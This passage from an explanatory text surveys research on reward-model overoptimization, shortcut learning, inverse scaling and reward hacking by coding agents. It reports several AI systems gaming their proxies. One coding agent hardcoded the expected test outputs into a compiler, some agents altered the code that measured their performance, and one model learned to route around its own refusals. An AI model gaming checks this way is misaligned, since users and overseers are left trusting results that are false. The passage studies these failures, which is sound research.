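Pan and colleagues wrote their flawed rewards by hand. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models often learn the reward from people's choices. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. They then have it write pairs of answers to many prompts, ask people which answer they prefer, and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

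The reward model gives each answer a score R. Training adjusts the scores so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance that people prefer A. A one-point lead for A means a 73% chance, and a three-point lead means a 95% chance.

The reward model is trained only on comparisons between answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. As the policy changes, its answers become unlike these, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Its scores keep rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls, which researchers call *overoptimization*. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the old answers would not generally solve the problem. A reward model that can't match human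 preferences everywhere will fit them best on the old answers, and this is usually not the best fit for the new ones.

The errors can be simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Length is another common example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

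By the definitions used here, the reward model is a stale proxy, but for the policy it is a misspecified reward, because the policy is still learning from the wrong scores. The optimizer also causes the shift, much as the woodcutting agent emptied its own forest. These experiments therefore show what happens when developers optimize a policy harder against a proxy that is going stale, not what a trained policy does when it pursues an old goal in a new environment.

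### A large model in place of human judges

Tracking the true quality of a policy's answers throughout training would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. They set the initial policy's average score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

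They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the method in the earlier illustration, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights.

Gao and colleagues use the KL divergence between the new policy and the initial one to measure how far either method moves the policy. Each answer from the new policy has a ratio, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the initial one. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's answers. It is zero if the policies are identical. If the new policy always gives one answer that the initial policy gave once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues define the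 distance d as its square root.

One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing among 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, it picked one about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model clearly makes mistakes too, and the experiment treats them as truth. Results for single questions are also noisy, so the curves below show averages over many questions.

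### Where the true score peaks

The average gold score first rose with distance and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the results well:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model and its data. Roughly, α measures the early gain and β measures how quickly further optimization reduces it.

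The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), with a score of α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the score returns to its starting value of zero.

The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β log d − β. This is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the score is β times that distance. The score returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

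Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. These values are made up, but the distances follow from n.

| Answers compared (n) | Distance (d) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

The true score peaks at d = 2, or about 147 answers. Comparing 10,000 answers gives a slightly worse result than comparing 10, but the true score wouldn't fall back to zero until d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. For reinforcement learning, made-up values of α = 0.45 and β = 0.15 put the peak at d = 7.4, with a score of 1.11.

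Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. But distances for best-of-n and reinforcement learning aren't comparable. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither score.

The normal model in the earlier illustration has no such peak and corresponds roughly to the α term alone. The gold score rose and then fell, so the proxies must have had another kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute this error mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data, and interpret β as a measure of that problem.

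β shrank steadily as the reward models grew, so larger reward models allowed a later and higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 of them, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger reward models did not get past this threshold much sooner. Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, note that this last result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artefact of the set-up.

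### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues also compared a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy for both. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which measures how far the proxy overstates a policy's quality, was also almost the same for both. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

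Too much optimization against the proxy lowered the true score of both policies, but the larger policy's score did not start to fall sooner, and the proxy did not overstate it by more. The larger policy also did better overall, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer the smaller one.

Comparing policies at equal distances doesn't show whether a stronger policy moves a different distance during training. In this case, the larger policy moved less in the same number of steps. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may start with a better model of how people answer, without putting more optimization pressure on the proxy.

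They tried only two policy sizes, which is little evidence for a general rule. They also think none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) complicates the result. It trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against language-model judges. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies scored higher. With judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps, compared with 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of the recorded run.

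According to the paper, these curves don't show that extra policy capacity is harmful in itself. A larger policy that moves farther per step would decline after fewer steps even if it peaked at the usual distance, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier one. In practice, though, a developer who chooses a stopping point by testing a small policy and then trains a large one for the same number of steps could go well past the large policy's peak.

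### When the policy is its own reward model

*Direct alignment* methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The policy's implicit reward for an answer is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when training began. Training raises the implicit reward of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

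Direct alignment algorithms can go wrong on unfamiliar answers too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give an example with one prompt and three possible answers. Two comparisons rank the first and second answers in opposite orders, and nobody has rated the third. The training loss is lowest whenever the policy treats the first two answers equally. A policy that always gives the third answer therefore does as well in training as one that gives each of the first two half the time.

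Their main experiments trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three direct alignment methods and seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. The models' win rate rose and then fell as they moved further from the starting model. Under loose constraints, they often did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

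The smallest model did worst here. Under the same constraints, it moved further from its starting point than the larger models and overoptimized almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with one of the methods.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that summary length explained much more of the variation in implicit reward in the smallest model than in the two larger ones. They suggest that models with limited capacity extrapolate from simple features. Length was only part of the problem, because correcting for it in the training objective did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

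These results favour larger models more strongly than Gao and colleagues' results do, but they don't isolate the effect of a stronger policy. The policy and the implicit reward model are the same network, so making it larger improves both. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models tolerate more optimization even when the policy stays the same size, so a better reward model could explain the whole advantage.

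### How much optimization the comparisons can support

If a reward model becomes unreliable beyond some distance, developers need to know how that distance depends on the number of human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed.

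The limit combines two upper bounds. A policy that stays within a divergence of K can raise the average true score by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores. The second bound comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. Under the model's assumption that the answers' true scores are independent, these comparisons give no information about the rest, so the policy can at best pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. If a fraction p of answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

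With p = 0.01, for example, the second ceiling is about 2.5σ for 1,000 comparisons and 4.2σ for 300,000, so 300 times as much data raises it by only about 70%. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimization can gain little more from the comparisons.

This argument explains why the true score stops rising, but not why it falls. Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the limit by using an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected true value given the comparisons. An answer nobody has compared gets an average score. This proxy is right on average about any policy developers derive from it, so optimizing it harder never lowers the expected true score. The true score can fall only if the reward model overrates some unfamiliar answers and the policy learns to produce them, as with apologies or long answers.

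In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gain grew almost in proportion to √(log M), which explained about 95% or more of the variation in every setting. For the smallest proxy, log M fit about as well. M and √M fit much worse.

The researchers selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy. Their formula therefore shows how much optimization the data can support, but not whether a larger policy would exceed that limit sooner.

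### Refreshing the reward model

Instead of collecting more comparisons of old answers, developers can collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, and the curve starts again with the same coefficients at each stage. The total score is then

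k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refreshing the reward model adds βd log k to the final score. In the example above, a single refresh halfway to d = 7.4 would raise that score from 1.11 to 1.88. Gao and colleagues did not test the assumptions behind this estimate.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four rounds of reward model retraining and a 410-million-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied new labels in each round. Without retraining, the policy's gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. With retraining, the score stayed positive even at large divergences when the policy restarted from its original weights each round. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

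The best variant pooled the comparisons from all the rounds, so by the end its reward model had four times as much data as in the first round. More data alone can't explain the improvement, because two other variants kept the amount of data constant and still clearly beat the first round. One used only the latest comparisons, and the other sampled from all rounds. Wolf and colleagues ran the latest-only variant on four random seeds instead of the usual eight, so that result is less certain.

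Restarting the policy also mattered. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. A better reward model can do little for a policy that has stopped producing good alternatives. Because the successful variants restart the policy, they do not test the formula of Gao and colleagues, which assumes that the policy keeps moving from where the last stage ended.

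*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) updates the reward model and the policy in turn, using fresh simulated choices. It reports that earlier methods of this kind "tank" after some number of batches. Preventing this required changing the rule for updating the policy, so refreshing the reward model frequently may not be enough on its own.

To update the reward model without new labels, Ackermann and colleagues retrained it on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose answers the current policy was more likely to write. For a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised posts, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds.

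Much of this gain seems to have come from another change in the method, which measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one and so lets the policy move further. In a test with one seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The reweighting was also mild, because the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001 to keep training stable. A pair of answers that had become a million times more likely counted only about 1% more.

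A reward model doesn't always go stale when the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and tested it on questions with an answer key that the judge never saw. Across the 25,600 answers that a 1.7-billion-parameter policy wrote during a training run, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Correctness may be easier to judge than helpfulness in unfamiliar answers, and the policy might still have learned to exploit the judge's errors in a longer run.

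## Larger image and language models that rely on shortcuts

A reward model that keeps giving longer answers higher scores has learned a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes it right. Image classifiers learn shortcuts too. If most training photographs of ducks show water and most of those of sparrows show land, a network can get most labels right from the background alone. The training labels are all correct, but the background becomes a stale proxy once people start photographing ducks in fields.

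A classifier gives one answer and takes no further steps, so we can't learn much about execution skill from it. But researchers can easily train classifiers in many sizes, which makes them useful for studying goal learning, particularly whether larger networks are more or less likely to learn the shortcut.

### Waterbirds on land

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used two image collections in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. In Waterbirds, networks must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird. In CelebA, they must tell blond hair from other hair, and hair colour is correlated with gender. Each collection has four groups, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The researchers measured the average error and the *worst-group error*, which is the error in whichever group a network handles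 worst.

With ordinary training, the worst-group error was high at every network size. The researchers therefore divided each picture's weight in training by its group's share of the data. If waterbirds on land made up 2% of the pictures, each one would get a weight of 50. Mistakes on rare groups then add more to the training loss, which should make a network less likely to rely on the background.

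This worked well only for small networks. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new pictures. The largest networks made no mistakes in training, but their worst-group error on new pictures was over 60%. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small classifier and at least 42.4% for classifiers large enough to fit every training picture. Average error fell as size increased in both collections.

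The extra weight has little effect once a network fits every training picture, because no large errors are left to correct. A large network can do this by learning the shortcut and memorising each exception by details that don't carry over to new pictures. Sagawa and colleagues suggest training tends to favour whichever solution requires less memorising.

Their simulated data illustrate this. The shortcut matches the label in 90% of 3,000 training examples and is easy to read, while the intended feature is noisy. At these noise levels, the best rule that uses only the intended feature gets about 16% of examples, or roughly 480, wrong. The shortcut is wrong only on the 300 exceptions, so relying on it leaves fewer examples to memorise. This count is rough because a classifier can combine both features. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, against about 55% for the largest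 ones. When they replaced the shortcut with noise, or made the exceptions as common as the other examples, large models did best on the worst group too.

Discarding data from the common groups also helped. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group.

In these experiments, increasing network size made goal learning worse. The small networks did better on rare groups because they had learned a rule that worked on any background, not because they were worse at following the background. The result therefore doesn't test the strict form of the claim, which compares agents with the same learned goal. But it is evidence against the hope that larger networks are always more likely to learn the intended goal.

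### When better models stay better

A much larger survey, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), found the opposite pattern. It trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and compared each model's accuracy on new images from the same source as its training data with its accuracy on images from a different source, such as satellite photographs from later years or wildlife cameras in new places.

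When plotted on a suitable scale, the two accuracies usually fell close to a straight line. Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy on the original test explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newer version of it. For the satellite photographs, the figure was 98.4%. In the data sets where the researchers checked, changing a network's size or training time moved it along the line and rarely away from it.

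The scale is the *probit*, written Φ⁻¹, which stretches out differences close to 0% and 100%. In the simplest version of the researchers' theory,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ slope · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before)

With a slope of 0.7, as in one of the paper's simulations, a model with 60% accuracy falls to 57% after the shift, one with 80% falls to 72%, and one with 99% falls to 95%. Models that score higher before the shift still score higher after it, but the model that starts at 80% drops the most.

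The theory assumes that the data shift in a random direction, chosen without regard to the models. When there are many features, such a shift is unlikely to do much to the particular ones a model uses. But the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. Moving ducks from water to land is closer to this adversarial case, because it changes the feature that the classifier relies on.

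Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. In one data set, models look for tumours in tissue samples, and the test samples come from a new hospital that prepares and photographs its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the relationship, with accuracy on the original pictures explaining only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy ones.

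*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can even reverse the relationship, so that models that are more accurate before a shift are less accurate after it. Shortcuts can contribute by taking the place of the features that matter. The role of wrong labels fits the account of memorisation above, since a model has to fit them using details that don't help on other data.

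The findings on Waterbirds and on the line can both hold for the same pair of models. In a made-up example, a small classifier is right in 85% of cases where the shortcut works and 73% where it fails. A large classifier is right in 97% of cases where it works and 58% where it fails. The 73% and 58% are close to the best Waterbirds results for small and large models. Before the change, the shortcut fails in 10% of cases. The table gives each model's accuracy, with the drop in brackets.

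| Cases where the shortcut fails | Small classifier | Large classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (before the change) | 83.8% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 82.6% (1.2) | 89.2% (3.9) |
| 50% | 79.0% (4.8) | 77.5% (15.6) |
| 100% | 73.0% (10.8) | 58.0% (35.1) |

The large classifier's performance drops more after every change, but it falls below the small one's only if the shortcut fails in more than about 44% of cases. The large classifier would therefore still do better in a survey of moderate shifts, but worse in a test of only the rare groups.

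### Redefining π

Language models also rely on shortcuts, such as the usual meaning of a word. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest in 2022 to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that 11 of the 99 submissions won prizes, though none met the standard for the two higher awards.

In the winning task called Redefine, one prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The model has to choose between 4, correct under the new definition, and 3. People found the task easy, but in every model family in the contest, the largest model did worse than the smallest, and over half of the families ended at or below chance.

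The usual meaning of π fits almost all the text these models were trained on, but the prompt makes it out of date. Unlike the agent in the red-door maze, the model has all the information it needs to detect the change. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. They worry that a model could keep giving an outdated answer even after a search engine has supplied the new one.

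The smaller models may not have understood the redefinition any better than the larger ones. A model could choose 4 because that digit has just appeared in "462". It would then be right only because it relied on a different cue, like the clerk's less diligent colleague.

Two other tasks show how a new skill can lower performance. In Memo Trap, the model has to write a sentence that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Most model families got steadily worse at this with size, as they became better at recalling the proverb, and GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model. In Prompt Injection, the model has to copy or capitalise sentences without obeying any instructions in them. Performance improved with size at first and then declined, because larger models had become good enough at following instructions to follow the ones in the sentences too.

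The contest shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are, since the entrants were looking for them. The organisers did check the entries on model families that the entrants couldn't access.

### Some of the trends reverse

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) repeated all eleven tasks with Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As the models got larger, accuracy fell and then rose again on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and still fell on four, including Redefine. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tasks.

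| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Round to significant figures | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
| Repeat a sentence without correcting it | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine, with one solved example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |

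Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor task". In the rounding task, the distractor is to round to a number of decimal places. Small models can do neither task and mostly guess. Medium-sized models can do the distractor, so they are wrong more consistently. The largest models can ignore it and do what the prompt asks. If this is right, testing models over a limited range of sizes can easily give the wrong idea of how larger ones will perform. The researchers call the explanation speculative and did not test it. Performance also recovered only partly on some tasks, such as sentence copying.

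One solved example stopped the decline on Redefine and raised the largest model's score from 44.1% to 69.1%. The model could therefore already use the new meanings more often than its first score suggested, but it needed an example to show that the task required them. A few randomly placed coins had a similar effect in CoinRun, but the agents had to be trained on them.

Some current models make few errors on Redefine. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested three models on the same 1,244 questions. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. When the researchers removed the redefinitions, both GPT models went back to the usual meanings about 98% of the time, so they were switching meanings as the prompt required. The three models differ in training as well as size, so the results don't show that size alone caused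 the improvement.

The same paper describes a failure that remains when a contract's definitions are missing. Contracts often define ordinary words such as "Products" or "Term" more narrowly than usual. In the paper's examples, GPT-5.6 Terra answered questions about a contract correctly when it had the definition and incorrectly when it didn't. Without the definition, the usual meaning is a sensible guess. A more capable model can't recover a definition it hasn't been given, but it could detect that one might be missing and request it.

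*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) reports less encouraging results than the Redefine scores. It studied models that label data according to a supplied definition. Larger models were not consistently easier to steer, and models stayed highly confident when the meaning they had learned for a category did not match the definition.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) asked eight models about physical quantities in video clips and changed the scale stated in the question. For four models, a tenfold increase in the stated scale typically changed the answer only about fivefold. All eight, including the strongest, were most accurate at the original scale. The models responded least to the stated scale in ordinary internet footage, and most of them responded to it best in clips with the background removed, so they may have been estimating size partly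 from familiar surroundings.

### Longer reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Varying the length of this reasoning tests the strict form of the claim more closely than varying model size does, because the same trained model answers each time.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told a model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. They varied the amount of reasoning either by asking for more or less of it, or by letting the model reason freely, collecting five responses to each question and ranking them by length.

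Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning, whichever method the researchers used. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest, but only when it chose the length itself. Its long reasoning may therefore have been a sign that it was already confused, rather than the cause of its mistakes. Claude Opus 4's result is better evidence that longer reasoning reduced accuracy. OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

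Familiar wording misled o3 in another way. When the researchers phrased the irrelevant statements like famous paradoxes, o3 did better when the prompt contained more of them. Gema and colleagues think the extra statements made the paradox harder to recognise, so the model focused on the simple question instead.

The shortcut a model relies on can change with how long it reasons. In a task about predicting grades, longer reasoning led several models to drop a reasonable first guess and rely on plausible but misleading features. Giving the models a few solved examples largely corrected this. Longer reasoning did little harm on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, which were chosen because larger models did worse on them. This suggests that larger size and longer reasoning cause errors for different reasons. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

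### What larger models learn from the same examples

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that capability can improve what a model learns. Ren, Wang and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on the same 20,480 mathematics problems, each with a long, correct solution that included false starts and checks. The table gives the percentage scores before and after training.

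| Parameters | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 58.9 → 56.2 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 22.0 → 33.7 | 35.0 → 33.7 |
| 4 billion | 70.8 → 86.2 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 35.5 → 64.8 | 49.2 → 47.7 |
| 8 billion | 76.8 → 90.1 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 55.2 → 69.5 | 54.8 → 56.6 |
| 14 billion | 77.8 → 95.1 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 61.8 → 74.4 | 64.2 → 68.9 |

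The largest model improved on all four tests, although the training used only mathematics problems. The smallest got slightly worse on three of them, including mathematics. Ren and colleagues conclude that the stronger models learned how to reason, while the weakest copied the look of reasoning. On one problem, the smallest model wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of space. After training, its answers on the mathematics test averaged 16,800 tokens (words or pieces of words), against about 5,300 for the largest model.

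The pattern is less regular than Ren and colleagues' summary suggests. They write that the smallest model gained little or nothing on every test, but its score on broad knowledge rose by 11.7 points, almost as much as the largest model's. The 4-billion-parameter model gained the most on that test. The larger models also had more knowledge before this training began, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that capability is more than the number of parameters.

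The smallest model here relied on length as a shortcut, as did the smallest model that Rafailov and colleagues trained to summarise posts. In the waterbird experiments, however, the large networks relied on the shortcut. The difference may be due to how much the shortcut limits performance on the training data. A large classifier could fit every label by using the background and memorising a few exceptions. A model that learns only to write at length still predicts the next word of a solution badly, so training keeps improving it, and a larger model has more room to improve.

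Training also made the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models less safe. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model gave a fully harmful answer to 20.0% of a set of dangerous requests. This rose to 53.7% after training on long solutions, but only to 23.3% when the researchers trained it on the same problems with only the final solutions. They suggest that the long solutions taught the model to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and that it then treated its own tendency to refuse as another obstacle. The researchers did not run this test on the two smaller models, so it is unknown whether the habit grows stronger with size.

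## Coding agents that satisfy visible tests

A *coding agent* is a language model that can run commands, edit files and test its own programs, whereas the models in the previous section mostly gave a single answer. Users often judge an agent's code by automated tests, because reading tens of thousands of new lines is impractical. Passing the tests is then a proxy for working software, but a program can pass them without working.

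Three studies seem to disagree about whether more capable models produce more such programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found fewer problems with stronger models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two models of the same size and found far more cheating in one. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), larger models trained on flawed tests cheated more than smaller ones. In a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) expect reward hacking to get worse as models get smarter, because stronger optimization pushes a model into the blind spots of a simplified reward.

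### Single features and combinations

Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task came with a written specification and a set of visible tests, which the agent could run any number of times. The researchers then ran a set of hidden tests on the finished program. The tasks averaged 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones.

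The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden ones combine features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, and a reference program for each task passes every test. The researchers define the *reward hacking gap* as

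gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The hidden pass rate corresponds to what earlier sections called the level, and the gap resembles the drop.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps between their visible and hidden pass rates. But almost all agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so their gap is roughly 100% minus the hidden pass rate. The finding therefore mostly means that stronger models write better programs.

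The agents often built features that worked separately but not together. This caused far more of the failures than deliberate cheating, which was rare. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows did not handle columns from a joined table. Weaker models made this kind of mistake more often, so it is at least partly a capability failure, although the visible tests also gave the agents no reason to connect the features.

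The result for Claude Code, an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, fits the trend poorly. Its gaps were about 43 to 48 points, although its model was among the strongest in the study.

Gaps were larger on longer tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, or about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. However, length explained only 21% of the variation. The longer tasks also did not have more visible tests. The parser has one visible test for every 33 lines of reference code, and the kernel has one for about every 3,000. Long programs may have larger gaps because they are harder to write or because the tests check so little of them.

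Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed effects. It cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one counts for 9 points. On a task to write a C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points.

### More search with the same model

This part of the study comes closest to testing the strict form of the claim, because researchers can increase search without retraining the model. Zhao and colleagues combined each agent with three search methods. *Linear* keeps revising one program and returns the last version. *Autoresearch* also revises one program but keeps the version with the best visible score. *AIDE* explores several branches and develops the most promising program.

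All four researchers work at Weco AI, and three of them wrote the paper that introduced AIDE, so they have an interest in how it compares. The results don't obviously favour AIDE, which gave the highest hidden scores with the agent Codex but the largest gaps with another agent, OpenCode.

Longer search did not remove the gap between visible and hidden scores. With Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started smaller and grew in later steps, and the worst gaps often grew too. With Autoresearch, the typical gap changed less. The results don't include the hidden scores themselves, so some gaps may have widened only because the visible score rose.

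In one run on the compiler task, the hidden score clearly fell. Codex first wrote a 7,900-line compiler. It later produced a program that stored the expected output for each visible test and compiled nothing. AIDE chose the second program because its visible score was higher. The table compares both programs with a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written earlier under human supervision.

| Compiler | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
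|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, earlier version | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Codex, version AIDE chose | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Claude's supervised compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

More search lowered the hidden score from 43% to 0%. Similarly, in the earlier illustration, agents that compared many options were more likely to pick a trap. The table also shows that the gap is a poor measure of quality. Codex's earlier compiler has a smaller gap than Claude's but is much worse, and a program that fails every test has no gap. Claude's hidden score is somewhat inflated because half the hidden tests came from a public collection that its developers had already used.

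An earlier study in the paper's appendix gives figures for more steps. Three models from late 2025 tried to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the code on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks with a visible gain but no real one, which counted as hacking, rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The rise does not mean that the code got worse, because an agent that had achieved nothing by step 10 began to count as hacking if it later sped up the code only in isolation.

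### Two models with the same base

Thaman recorded what agents did as well as whether their answers were right. The tasks covered data processing, searching through logs, making programs faster and reconstructing missing records. Each could be solved honestly, but the agent could also take shortcuts such as skipping a required check, reading answers it was not supposed to use or changing the code that measured its performance. Thaman used fixed rules to search the logs for these *exploits*. A manual check of 50 flagged runs confirmed 94% of them, and a check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits.

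The central comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which start from the same base model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly to imitate good answers, whereas it trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

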